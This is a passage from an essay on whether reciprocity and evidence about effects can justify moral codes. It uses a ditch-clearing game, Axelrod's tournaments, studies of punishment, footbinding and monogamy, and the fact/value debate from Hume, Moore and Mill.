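These thresholds apply only if the players care as much about next year's points as this year's. If Omar values next year's points only 80 per cent as much, a 75 per cent chance of another round counts as only a 60 per cent chance, and tit for tat fails. People who are poor, old or about to move away may have good reason to care less about the future, so reciprocity may give them less reason to cooperate.

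### Axelrod's tournaments

The thresholds show when two people who already follow tit for tat have no reason to stop, but not how well tit for tat does against other rules. To find out, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts around 1980 to write computer programs that would play the repeated game with these payoffs. He received 14 entries and added a program that chose at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself.

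Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat was the simplest program entered and won with an average of 504 points per game. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would have scored 600 each. The eight highest-scoring programs were all "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect.

Axelrod then published the results and held another tournament, with 62 entries and games of uncertain length. Although the entrants knew what had won before, tit for tat won again, and all but one of the top 15 programs were nice. Axelrod also simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common over time. One program that exploited weaker ones did well at first but declined once its victims had nearly disappeared.

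Tit for tat cannot score more than its opponent in any single game, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won because it got many opponents to cooperate and lost very little to the others. It would have done badly in a knockout competition, where a program has to beat its opponent to advance.

Tit for tat's success depended on which programs it played against. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. When someone entered it in the second, it came 24th, because some of the new programs exploited its delay in retaliating. The tournaments are good evidence that a reciprocator can do well among many kinds of players, but they don't show that one form of reciprocity is best everywhere.

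### Mistakes, forgiveness and extortion

In Axelrod's tournaments, programs never made a move by mistake. Suppose instead that Ines and Omar both follow tit for tat, and Omar neglects the ditch one year because he is ill. Ines neglects it the next year, while Omar copies her earlier cooperation and clears his half. They then swap roles every year and average 2.5 points each, until another mistake either restores cooperation or makes them both defect. Over a very long game with occasional mistakes, two players who follow tit for tat average only 2.25 points.

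If the chance of another round is more than 2/3, Ines would do better to ignore Omar's lapse. But if she ignores every lapse, he can stop clearing the ditch. As a compromise, she can forgive some defections at random. When another round is almost certain, Omar gains 2 points now from a single defection and loses 3 points next year if Ines retaliates. If she forgives with probability *g*, his expected loss is 3(1 − *g*), so he gains nothing overall by defecting as long as *g* is at most 1/3. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations whose members made mistakes, and found that tit for tat helped cooperation get started but then gave way to a version that forgave about a third of defections.

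William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a much less generous way to reciprocate in 2012. They showed that a player can make their own gain above 1 point a fixed multiple of the other player's. To make it three times as large, Omar would cooperate with these chances:

- 11/13 after both cooperated
- 1/2 after he alone cooperated
- 7/26 after she alone cooperated
- 0 after both defected

If Ines always cooperates, Omar cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. He averages about 3.73 points and she about 1.91. She can punish him by defecting, but then she drops to 1 point, so if she is selfish she may put up with his extortion. Extortion works badly between two extortioners, though, because they end up with 1 point each. The example shows that people can respond to each other's conduct, and even cooperate most of the time, on very unfair terms.

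Reciprocity is also harder in large groups. If one of 20 households neglects a shared canal, the others can retaliate by neglecting it too, but that hurts everyone. People can instead help those with a reputation for helping others, but they usually belong to several groups. Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*, find that under a range of realistic conditions, reputation in a smaller group undermines reputation in a larger one. For example, an official who gives public contracts to cousins may gain a good reputation within the family while harming the city.

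### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

So far Ines and Omar have cared only about their own points. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) describes people who also ask what would happen if everyone did as they do. Such a person gives weight *k* to the points they would get if the other player acted the same way, and weight 1 − *k* to the points they actually get.

Suppose Omar will clear his half of the ditch. If Ines clears hers, she values that at 3, because she gets 3 and Omar is already doing the same. If she doesn't, she gets 5 but would get 1 if he did the same, so she values defecting at 5(1 − *k*) + *k*, or 5 − 4*k*. She therefore cooperates when *k* is at least 1/2. This assumes she must choose one act or the other. If she can also randomize between them, she cooperates fully only when *k* is at least 2/3, because below that she would prefer to defect some of the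 time.

Ines's reasoning differs from altruism. An altruist who gives weight *a* to Omar's points compares 3 + 3*a* with 5, and cooperates when *a* is at least 2/3. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, call altruism purely consequentialist because an altruist considers only what people actually get. Ines also considers an outcome that she knows will not happen.

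A little of this morality can be worse than none. If Omar is going to defect, Ines values cooperating at 3*k* and defecting at 1, so she prefers to cooperate when *k* is more than 1/3. If *k* is 0.4, she would cooperate with a defector but defect against a cooperator. She then can't credibly threaten to defect forever, so grim trigger fails:

| Weight *k* | When grim trigger can sustain cooperation |
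| --- | --- |
| 0 | *w* is at least 0.5 |
| 0.2 | *w* is at least 0.375 |
| 0.4 | Never |
| 0.5 or more | The players cooperate without it |

#### Why evolution might favour such people

Alger and Weibull argue that evolution favours a particular value of *k*. In their model, people can't see one another's preferences, but they may meet people like themselves more often than they would by chance, because they tend to deal with relatives, neighbours or members of the same religion. The "index of assortativity", *s*, measures this tendency, from 0 if people meet at random to 1 if they meet only their own type.

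Suppose a few newcomers behave differently from the established residents. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability *s* and a resident with probability 1 − *s*. A newcomer's average payoff therefore gives weight *s* to the payoff when both players act like newcomers, and weight 1 − *s* to the payoff when a newcomer meets a resident. A resident with *k* equal to *s* tries to maximise this same weighted average. Such residents already do what would be best for a newcomer, so newcomers can at most equal them. If people meet at random, *s* is zero and the same argument favours pure selfishness.

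Unlike Gauthier's conditional cooperators, these people do not have to recognise one another. However, the result is less general than it first appeared. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample and a way to repair the theorem. It also shows that if players can choose at random in equilibrium, the result fails and any stable preference leads people to behave like altruists.

Even a fully repaired theorem would explain a motive without justifying it. The favoured value of *k* depends on who meets whom, but meeting more strangers in a large city is no reason for people to be more selfish. Kitcher admires work in evolutionary game theory but thinks it explains only what he calls "nice behavior", not how people came to reflect on their conduct and judge it.

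### Many stable arrangements

The main difficulty for a defence of morality based on reciprocity is that reciprocity can support too many codes. According to the folk theorem in game theory, nearly any pattern of play can be stable if the players care enough about the future and each averages more than the others could hold them down to. In the ditch game that threshold is 1 point, because Ines can always get at least 1 by defecting.

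Suppose Ines clears her half every year and Omar clears his only every other year. She averages 1.5 points a year and he averages 4. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. In a year when Omar does nothing, Ines gets 0 for her work, but she keeps clearing because the alternative is 1 point a year from then on. She is more tempted to defect in a year when he does his share, because she would gain 2 points at once. Keeping to the pattern is still better for her if *w* is at least about 0.84. So both can have good reason to keep an arrangement that gives Omar most of the benefit. Permanent neglect of the ditch is also stable.

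People who ask what would happen if everyone did the same can escape some bad arrangements. Suppose two traders can each use either of two measures. They get 2 points each if both use the better one, 1 each if both use the worse one, and nothing if their measures differ. If both now use the worse one, neither a selfish trader nor an altruist has a reason to switch alone, since that would leave both traders with nothing. But suppose a trader gives weight *k* to what would happen if both made the same choice, and the remaining weight to what would actually happen. Switching alone is then worth 2*k* to that trader and staying is worth 1, so the trader will switch if *k* is more than 1/2.

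This works because the traders are in the same position. When positions differ, as they do on the canal, people can disagree about what counts as doing the same, just as they can under the golden rule.

### Binmore on fairness

The economist Ken Binmore thinks fairness norms evolved because they let people settle on one of many stable arrangements without fighting over it each time. In *Natural Justice* (2005), he compares choosing an arrangement to choosing which side of the road to drive on. It matters a great deal that everyone chooses the same side, but neither side is truly right. People keep to the arrangement because it is stable, so they don't need moral truth to choose or enforce it.

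Binmore thinks our sense of fairness resembles bargaining behind a veil of ignorance, and that it may have grown out of food sharing. Hunters who don't know who will be lucky tomorrow have reason to agree to share the catch, as insurance. Unlike Harsanyi, Binmore denies that people would simply choose the arrangement with the highest expected well-being, because nobody outside society could make the losers keep to it. Anyone who turned out to have the worse position would ask to go behind the veil again. He concludes that people will instead settle on arrangements that share the gains roughly equally.

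To decide what counts as an equal gain, people have to compare one person's benefits with another's. Binmore thinks they learn how to do this from their culture, and that the standards they use change over time until a "fair" agreement gives each side only what it would have got through its bargaining power. If Omar's family has always been stronger, people may come to believe that 4 points for him and 1.5 for Ines is a fair division.

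Binmore accepts this because he wants to explain fairness without claiming any authority for it. His theory still gives reformers useful advice, which is to look for another stable arrangement that people can reach from the present one and use existing ideas of fairness to get everyone to adopt it. But Ines can't use the theory to show that the present division is wrong, only that she and Omar could have a different one.

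### Punishment can uphold almost any rule

Groups too large for tit for tat can punish individual offenders. But if punishing makes the punisher worse off, cooperators who don't punish can exploit those who do (Henrich and Boyd 2001). Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed that people can solve this problem by also punishing anyone who fails to punish, but that this solution can enforce almost any rule.

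Suppose a village requires families to hold ruinous funerals. A family loses 2 points by obeying and is penalized 5 points for disobeying. It loses 1 point by punishing an offender and is also penalized 5 points for refusing to punish. Each family then does best to obey and to punish anyone who does not, although they would all be 2 points better off without the rule. The calculation about penalties would be the same if the rule required families to clear the canal instead, because it doesn't depend on whether the rule does any good.

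*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* questions whether real people punish those who fail to punish, and considers it premature to conclude that punishment can stabilise every kind of behaviour. Fowler's (2005) model in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation* suggests that punishment can enforce only behaviour that improves payoffs. It probably matters that people in this model can stay out of the joint activity. Villagers who can easily leave need not put up with ruinous funerals, but most people can't easily leave their society.

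Other work supports the more pessimistic conclusion. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports an experiment in which punishment supported destructive behaviour as well as cooperation. In the model in *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms of cooperation*, harmful norms are as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, because a norm's evolution depends on how much it burdens the individual, not on whether it benefits the group.

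Competition between groups might eliminate some harmful codes. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, argue that when groups have different stable norms, the norms that make a group more successful can spread. For example, among the cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan, the Nuer had customs about marriage payments that helped them maintain larger tribes than the Dinka, and so field larger forces. The Nuer expanded rapidly into Dinka territory in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and often absorbed the people they defeated.

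This process ranks stable codes by how well they help groups expand, so a code that made people happier but worse at fighting could lose. Someone who claims the winning code is better still has to explain why expansion is a good standard, and the Dinka would have had reason to reject that standard.

### People who cannot return a benefit or a harm

Every threshold for *w* depends on the other player's ability to respond. If Ines could neither help Omar later nor withhold anything from him, he would get 5 points by exploiting her and 3 by cooperating in every round. Making future rounds more likely would only give him more chances to exploit her. Bargaining theories face the same exclusion problem, and repeating the game does not solve it.

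Other people can protect those who cannot reciprocate. A village can sustain a rule against neglecting infants by punishing anyone who neglects one and anyone who ignores the neglect. But the same kind of punishment could also sustain a rule requiring parents to abandon disabled infants. Villagers who care about infants have a reason to want the protective rule, but that reason comes from their concern, not from reciprocity.

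## How far the effects of a moral code can be known

Models of repeated dealings specify the payoffs in advance, but the effects of a moral code in a real society have to be discovered. Every position discussed so far depends on those effects. Hume claimed that everyone gains from rules of property, Copp that some codes meet a society's needs better than others, and Hinckfuss that morality makes conflicts worse. These are factual claims, and philosophers can easily be wrong about them.

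### What would have to be shown

To show that one moral code has better effects than another, we need to compare it with a realistic alternative. It isn't fair to compare a code that people sometimes break with one that we imagine them keeping perfectly. The effects of even a simple alternative are hard to predict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about what would happen if everyone made moral decisions by calculating the overall good. Without such a society to observe, some, including Harsanyi, have argued that trust would break down, while Peter Singer and David Lewis have argued that it would not.

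The comparison also has to cover a long period. A rule that lets the canal villagers use more water might improve harvests for ten years and then ruin the fields with salt. And we have to separate the code's effects from those of other causes. If tolerant societies are richer, tolerance may have made them rich, or being rich may have made it easier to be tolerant.

Researchers cannot control for other causes by assigning moral codes to societies at random, as they would assign treatments in a medical trial, so they rely on ethnographies, experimental games and censuses.

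### What people approve of

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. In 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from ethnographies of 60 societies around the world, they found 962 moral judgments of these behaviours, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who reportedly admired open theft as a show of dominance.

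This is good evidence that societies share some values, but it only covers what people praise and doesn't show what happens when they act on it. The categories are also broad enough to cover codes with opposite effects. For example, seeking revenge and forgiving someone who apologised both counted as reciprocity. Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly people held each value, or which value won when two conflicted. A society that puts revenge first could therefore get the same score as one that puts peace in the group first, though life in them would be very different.

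Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies by having a computer count words associated with each value, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for bravery. They again found most of the values in most societies, but the method is rough. In 2,436 paragraphs from the earlier survey, human readers had found 138 about helping family. The computer picked out 579, including only 110 of those 138. It also detected fairness in 58 per cent of the original 60 societies, while the readers had found it in 15 per cent. The larger survey makes it less likely that the first 60 societies were unusual, but it provides no evidence about the effects of moral codes.

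### Fairness towards strangers

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports on games played for about a day's local wage by 2,148 people from 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania and wage workers in Missouri. In the simplest game, one player decided how much of the money to give an anonymous partner, who had to accept that amount. The average share given ranged from 26 to 47 per cent across the populations.

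People offered more in places where households bought more of their food instead of growing, hunting or catching it. Across the games, the share offered was about 2 to 3.4 percentage points higher for each 20-percentage-point increase in the share of calories bought. Christians and Muslims also made higher offers in some of the games, but so few participants belonged to neither religion that the researchers call any conclusion about religion "quite tentative". People in larger communities were more willing to give up money to punish a low offer.

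Henrich and colleagues think that norms of fairness spread because they helped strangers to trade. Their results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if fair-minded people found it easier to enter markets, or if something else, such as reliable courts, encouraged both trade and fairness. Two populations in New Guinea made relatively high offers although they bought little of their food, so there are evidently other ways to learn fairness towards strangers. We can learn from the study that markets and fairness are correlated, but not whether fairness towards strangers made anyone's life better.

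### The same game in 16 cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, came closer to isolating a cause. They had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a ten-round game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token put in. If everyone contributed all 20, each player would end the round with 32. But players got back only 0.4 of each token they contributed, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. In a second version, players could also pay one token to take three from another member.

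Allowing punishment increased contributions in 11 of the 16 cities. In Melbourne, the average rose from 4.9 tokens to 14.1. Contributions did not change significantly in the other five cities, and in Athens the average was 6.4 tokens without punishment and 5.7 with it. The cities differed mainly in whom people punished. Players in Boston rarely punished anyone who had contributed at least as much as they had, but players in Athens and Muscat often did, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. Students contributed less in cities with more of this antisocial punishment.

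A practice such as punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group poorer. Each token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's total, because the contributor gives up 1 and the group receives 1.6. Each token spent on punishment reduces the total by 4, because the punisher loses that token and the target loses 3. The punishment therefore has to produce nearly seven tokens of extra contributions per token spent for the group to break even.

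This experiment shows the effects of a practice, because people in each city played the same game with and without punishment. But the comparison between cities is again only a correlation. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and those countries differ from the others in many other ways. The game also lasted only ten rounds, and the students brought their existing moral habits to it.

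### Monogamy and crime

A rule about marriage affects a whole society for generations, so its effects are much harder to isolate. Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 2012 that norms of monogamy reduce crime and conflict. *The biology of cultural conflict* explains their argument that when some men marry several wives, other men have no prospect of marrying. With less to look forward to, these men care less about the future and are more likely to commit crimes, use violence and take drugs. If monogamy lets nearly every man marry, there are fewer such men, which benefits everyone.

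The claim about unmarried men seems to follow from simple arithmetic. If 25 men in a population of 100 men and 100 women marry an average of 2.6 wives each, they marry 65 women. That leaves 35 women for the other 75 men, so 40 men stay single.

Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato (2025), in *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out*, object to the claim that polygyny leaves many men unmarried, because it assumes equal numbers of men and women looking for a spouse. Suppose men marry women ten years younger and the population grows by 2 per cent a year. The women's age group is then about 22 per cent larger than the men's, so some men can have two wives without leaving other men single.

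Researchers tested the claim that polygyny keeps many men from marrying, using 84 million census records from 30 countries. If it did, regions with more polygyny should have had more unmarried men in their twenties. They found a significant association of this kind in only 6 of 74 censuses and the opposite association in 34. In the United States in 1880, counties with Mormon polygyny had a smaller proportion of unmarried young men than other western counties.

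These findings undermine one step of the argument, but monogamy might still reduce conflict in another way. *Integrating economic and evolutionary approaches to polygynous marriage* notes that Henrich and his co-authors also expected less conflict within households, partly because there would be no rival wives. The review describes some evidence that polygynous societies have more conflict, and other work that is inconclusive. Gaddy and colleagues think much of the evidence on conflict fails to rule out other explanations, including that conflict encourages polygyny. For now, the claim that monogamy reduces crime is plausible, but its correlational support is mixed.

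### The argument from survival

If direct evidence is hard to get, perhaps we can judge a code by how long it has lasted. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke argued that each person has only a small stock of reason and does better to draw on the experience of past generations. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) that groups with certain rules of property and honesty grew and displaced others, although nobody had understood what the rules would do. Many people infer from a code's survival that it must have good effects.

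Traditions can contain knowledge that nobody can state. Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes how some Amazonian peoples prepare bitter manioc by a long process that removes cyanide. A cook who skipped steps might notice nothing wrong, because low doses take years to cause serious illness. A reformer who dropped every step that nobody could explain could therefore do a lot of harm. Some moral rules may also have benefits that nobody can explain, which supports Hooker's preference for conventional rules when the estimated effects of competing codes are otherwise equal.

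#### Footbinding

Footbinding lasted for about a thousand years in China. Families bound their young daughters' feet so tightly that the bones broke, and many of the girls had difficulty walking as adults. The political scientist Gerry Mackie, in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), explains the practice as a convention of the marriage market. Families took bound feet as a sign that a woman would be faithful, so parents who did not bind their daughter's feet risked leaving her unable to marry.

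Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good marriage is worth 10 points to a family and binding a daughter's feet takes away 4. A daughter with bound feet is sure to marry well, so binding is always worth 6 points. A daughter with natural feet has a chance of marrying well equal to the proportion of families willing to accept her, so the value of not binding ranges from 0 points if no families are willing to 10 if all are. A family acting alone therefore does better to stop only when more than 60 per cent of the others would accept its daughter. Every family might wish the custom would end and still have a good reason to continue it, even if nobody punished those who stopped.

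Mackie's account also explains how foot-binding could end quickly. Reformers formed associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The members' children could marry one another, so a group of families could stop together while most others continued. Mackie cites figures from Tinghsien, a rural area south of Beijing, where the proportion of girls with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to zero in 1919.

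Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates offer a different explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017). They argue that binding kept girls sitting at spinning and other handwork, and that it declined when factory goods made this work less profitable. If they are right, footbinding brought the family income but injured the girl. On either explanation, the practice's survival is not evidence that it was good for the women.

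#### What makes a norm spread

Norms spread when people copy them or teach them to their children, whether or not the norms make anyone's life better. In *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution*, Irons discusses a theory that people tend to copy high-status individuals and to do what most of their neighbours do. On this theory, a harmful fashion that begins among the rich can spread because of their status and, once it is common, because most people follow it.

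A norm can also spread by leading its followers to have more children. Suppose that couples living by one code each raise three children who keep it, and couples living by another each raise two. If the groups start equal in size, the first will be more than seven times as large as the second after five generations, even if its members are hungrier and less happy.

The effect that spreads a norm is sometimes also good for people. Bauch and McElreath (2016), in *Disease dynamics and costly punishment can foster socially imposed monogamy*, simulated groups in which sexually transmitted infections reduced fertility. In large groups, people who punished polygyny caught fewer infections and had more children, so monogamy spread. People have their own reasons to want fewer infections, but the norm would have spread just as well if it had raised fertility by making women miserable.

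A practice may become common without a norm causing it. *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* uses data from 29 populations to argue that monogamy became the main form of marriage in unequal farming societies partly because few men were rich enough to support several wives. If so, the success of monogamous societies is weak evidence that a rule against polygyny is beneficial.

Hayek did not claim that surviving traditions are necessarily good, and remarked that cockroaches have survived too. A code's survival shows that it did not destroy the people who lived by it, but many stable codes, including very unjust ones, would pass that test.

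Scholars can disagree about the effects of even a well-known tradition. In a comment on Curry and colleagues' survey, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban say that the Indian norm against killing cows has led to overgrazing and starved both people and cattle. The anthropologist Marvin Harris argued in 1966 that the same norm helps poor farmers, who need live cattle to pull ploughs and provide milk and dung. To settle this, we would need to know how those farmers would have lived without the norm.

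### Effects that nobody can foresee

James Lenman argues in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that we can foresee only a tiny part of the effects of our acts and have no idea what the rest will be. Better research could not solve this problem, because many acts affect who will be born, and the effects of that continue for as long as there are people. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Killing her would have prevented Hitler's birth, but might have led to the birth of someone even worse.

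One reply is that the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out when we calculate expected value. Lenman doubts that complete ignorance entitles us to treat the possibilities as equally likely. Even if it does, he thinks the foreseeable effects give us only a very weak reason to act. He compares this to choosing between two plans for the D-Day landings when all we know is that one of them will lead to a dog breaking its leg.

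Bergström (1996), in *Reflections on Consequentialism*, argues that this ignorance also prevents us from defending act consequentialism by its fit with our moral judgments. To check the fit, we would have to know which acts the theory recommends, and its recommendations depend on the acts' long-term effects. He makes an exception for acts with foreseeable effects so terrible that nothing is likely to outweigh them. The objection is weaker against Hooker's defence of rule consequentialism because he uses expected effects, but he still needs reasonable estimates of them.

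In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Joanna Burch-Brown replies to Lenman that statistical theory can give us good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we don't know how a single act will turn out.

Suppose that each time someone keeps a rule, they do 1 unit of foreseeable good. The unforeseeable effects average zero but vary enormously, with a standard deviation of 100 units. If these effects are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that the total effect is good is:

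- about 50.4 per cent for one act
- about 84 per cent for 10,000 acts
- almost 100 per cent for a million acts

This reply suits moral codes particularly well, because a code guides millions of acts. But it works only if the unforeseeable effects do not systematically tend to be bad. If they averaged −2 units instead of zero, a million acts would almost certainly do harm overall. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argues that the most serious problem arises when we have reasons to expect large distant effects in opposite directions and do not know how to weigh those reasons. For example, a code that encourages large families might lead to more inventions or to more wars over land.

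Burch-Brown's reply is much more convincing for a rule against assault than for a whole way of life. We know that assaults hurt people, and we have no particular reason to think that preventing them makes the distant future worse. But codes that differ in how they treat family, property and religion could change a society's population, technology and politics in ways nobody can predict.

### Which comparisons the evidence supports

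We have good reason to think that groups do better with some code than with none, although researchers have no society without a code to study. In Herrmann and colleagues' game, contributions declined almost everywhere when players could not punish one another, even though those players had grown up with moral rules. On the canal, the difference between any code and none was also large enough that considerable errors would not erase it. This evidence supports a claim about the group, but a contractarian has to show that each member gains. A group could do better on average with a code even if one of its members was a slave who would have been better off without it.

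We can also be confident about the effects of some specific norms. Footbinding caused severe injuries that everyone could see soon after the binding, and girls with natural feet provided a comparison. The supposed benefits of monogamy are harder to establish because they depend on a longer chain of causes, from marriage to men's prospects to crime, and researchers have to check every link.

Nobody has comparable evidence for ranking whole codes. A code with only 20 rules, each of which could take two forms, would have over a million possible versions, but there are only about 200 countries to compare. We also can't evaluate each rule separately and add up the results, because rules affect one another. Permission to punish worked well in Boston and badly in Athens, where people used it differently.

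This is a serious difficulty for rule consequentialists, who need to identify the code with the best expected effects. They can still make estimates, but equally well-informed people may rank the leading codes differently, and the available evidence will not show who is right. Copp has a similar problem because he also needs to know which code is best for a society. Wong needs to know only whether a code is adequate. That is easier to judge, at least when the code leaves people hungry or afraid.

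Kitcher's approach of fixing particular problems also requires less knowledge, though his history of early ethics is partly speculative. People can change one rule, watch what happens, and change it back if necessary. But they may miss improvements that require several changes at once. Allowing punishment might do little good until people also stop taking revenge on those who punish them, so a society that only allowed punishment could wrongly conclude that punishment doesn't work.

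## Whether the standard of better outcomes can be justified

Even if the canal villagers knew every effect of every code, they would still need a standard for judging which outcomes are better before they could rank the codes. If a villager proposes a standard, such as the total harvest, someone may ask what justifies it. The villager can appeal to another standard, which raises the same question, justify the standard by the standard itself, or give no further reason.

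*Moral Principles*, an encyclopedia article about how people might justify such standards, illustrates the regress with adultery. Someone may think that adultery is wrong because it tends to break up families, and that breaking up families is wrong for some further reason. Eventually they will reach a principle, perhaps that people ought to be kind, for which they can give no further reason. If they can't justify that principle, they haven't justified anything they based on it.

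### How a standard can support itself

The villagers might try to choose a standard the way they choose a code, by asking what would happen if the valley adopted it.

| Standard the valley adopts | Code it then chooses | Total sacks | Smallest harvest | Does every household gain? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest total | C | 1,420 | 13 | No |
| Best for the worst off | B | 1,400 | 14 | No |
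| Every household must gain | A | 1,390 | 11 | Yes |

A villager who cares most about the total can defend the total standard by pointing out that the valley harvests most under it. One who cares most about the worst off can defend the worst-off standard by pointing out that nobody gets fewer than 14 sacks under it. One who thinks every household must gain will reject both, because the upstream households would lose under either. Each villager defends a standard by its effects and uses that same standard to judge them. Someone who wanted only to increase the number of goats in Texas could defend that goal in the same way.

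A standard can fail this test. If applying the total standard meant using up 30 sacks a year to measure everyone's grain, the valley would be left with 1,390 sacks, fewer than it would have under the worst-off standard. A villager who cared only about the total would then have to advise the neighbours to care about something else. But passing the test is little evidence for a standard if its rivals also pass.

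J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, noticed this circularity in his own argument in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He praised utilitarianism for being flexible enough to deal with a changing world, then admitted that this praise was "more self-recommendation than justification", since flexibility is a merit only because it is useful.

### How Copp stopped the regress

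Copp encountered the regress in his own theory. His first version relied on what it would be rational for a society to choose, and counted a choice as rational if it served the chooser's needs and values. The standing of a rule like "Do not steal" therefore depended on the standing of another rule, roughly "Seek to meet your needs", which might depend on yet another. Copp argued at the time that the regress was harmless. He even thought it an advantage that he could base his theory on a theory of rational choice without yet defending that theory. He later decided that this was no advantage, because someone would eventually have to defend it.

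His revised theory ends the chain of justification earlier by appealing directly to the society's needs and non-moral values, which removes the regress that worried him. But a villager who prefers the total standard can still ask why needs, rather than the size of the harvest, should justify a rule.

Copp can reply that he is explaining what wrongness is, as a physicist explains what weight is, and that a physicist need not justify the role of gravity to do so. He also separates morality's authority from rationality's and does not think either depends on the other.

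That last point seems fair, since a defence of morality that rested on rationality would only raise the same question about rationality. The comparison with weight is less helpful. A physicist with the wrong theory of weight will make wrong predictions about scales, but a villager who thinks wrongness depends on the total harvest need not make any wrong predictions. Copp has therefore declined to answer the objection. He may be entitled to, because every justification has to end somewhere, but he gives people who would end theirs elsewhere no reason to agree with him.

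### Hume and Moore on facts and values

In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume complained that writers on morality reason for a while about what is the case and then suddenly start saying what ought to be. He thought "ought" expressed a new relation, and that these writers should explain how they could deduce it from statements of an entirely different kind.

The complaint comes at the end of a long argument that reason alone cannot discover right and wrong. Hume points out that a sapling may grow up beside its parent tree and eventually destroy it. The sapling then stands in the same relation to the tree as a murderer to the parent he kills, but nobody blames the sapling. He says that if you examine a murder from every side, you will find only passions, motives and thoughts, and you won't find the vice until you notice your own feeling of disapproval.

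The argument "Code C produces the most grain, so we ought to adopt it" has the gap Hume describes. The villagers can fill it by adding the premise "We ought to adopt whichever code produces the most grain", but they will need more than facts about grain to argue for that premise. Hume's point doesn't show that the premise is false.

Hume thought we need feelings as well as reason to judge which outcomes are better. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry*, he says that we can use reason to work out what a practice will lead to, but that if we were indifferent to the end, we would be equally indifferent to the means. He imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't give a reason for hating pain. Hume concludes that reasons cannot go on forever, so people must want some things for their own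 sake. He also makes fun of philosophers who say that an act is good if it agrees with the rule of right, and then work out the rule from which acts are good.

An explanation of why someone hates their own pain can naturally end with a feeling. Ending there is less secure when arguing that one moral code is better than another, because people's feelings about a neighbour's harvest vary far more than their feelings about toothache.

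#### The open question

G. E. Moore thought that we could not even define "good" by describing the facts. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argues that whatever definition someone offers, we can still sensibly ask whether the thing it describes is good. Suppose someone defines "good" as "what we desire to desire". We can understand the question "Is it good to desire to desire wealth?" and doubt that the answer is yes. Under the definition, the question would mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire wealth?", which is plainly not what we are asking. In the same way, a villager who knows that Code C produces the most grain can still ask whether it is the best code, but would be confused to still ask whether it produces the most grain.

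According to Shackel (2021), Moore considers whether good is complex, meaningless or simple, and tries to rule out the first two. He concludes that good is a simple, indefinable property.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, critics have objected that the argument depends on the idea that a successful definition must appear uninformative. If a definition can be both correct and surprising, a question may seem open only because we have not yet seen that the definition is correct. Naturalists, who think moral properties are natural ones, also point out that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People used the word "water" for thousands of years before anyone knew that water was H2O, and they could have sensibly asked whether it was, even though the answer was yes. Goodness might similarly turn out to be well-being,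 or the meeting of needs.

These replies show that an open question is not enough to refute Copp or a utilitarian, but they do not help anyone choose between the two. Chemists accepted that water is H2O because this explained how water behaves, including what it breaks down into. But the villagers who favour the total and those who favour the worst off already agree about how everything in the valley behaves, so it is hard to see what further experiment would show one group that goodness had been the property the other group favours all along.

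### Mill's proof

John Stuart Mill agreed that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary way, by showing that it leads to something else that people already accept as good. But Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), did not think people had to choose their ends arbitrarily. He thought they could consider arguments capable of persuading the intellect to accept or reject an end, and that this amounted to proof in a larger sense. In the book's fourth chapter, his proof of *Utilitarianism* goes roughly like this:

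1. The only proof that something is visible is that people see it. Likewise, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
2. Each person desires their own happiness.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together.
4. People desire nothing except happiness, the things that are part of it, and the means to it.
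5. So happiness is the only ultimate end, and promoting it is the test of conduct.

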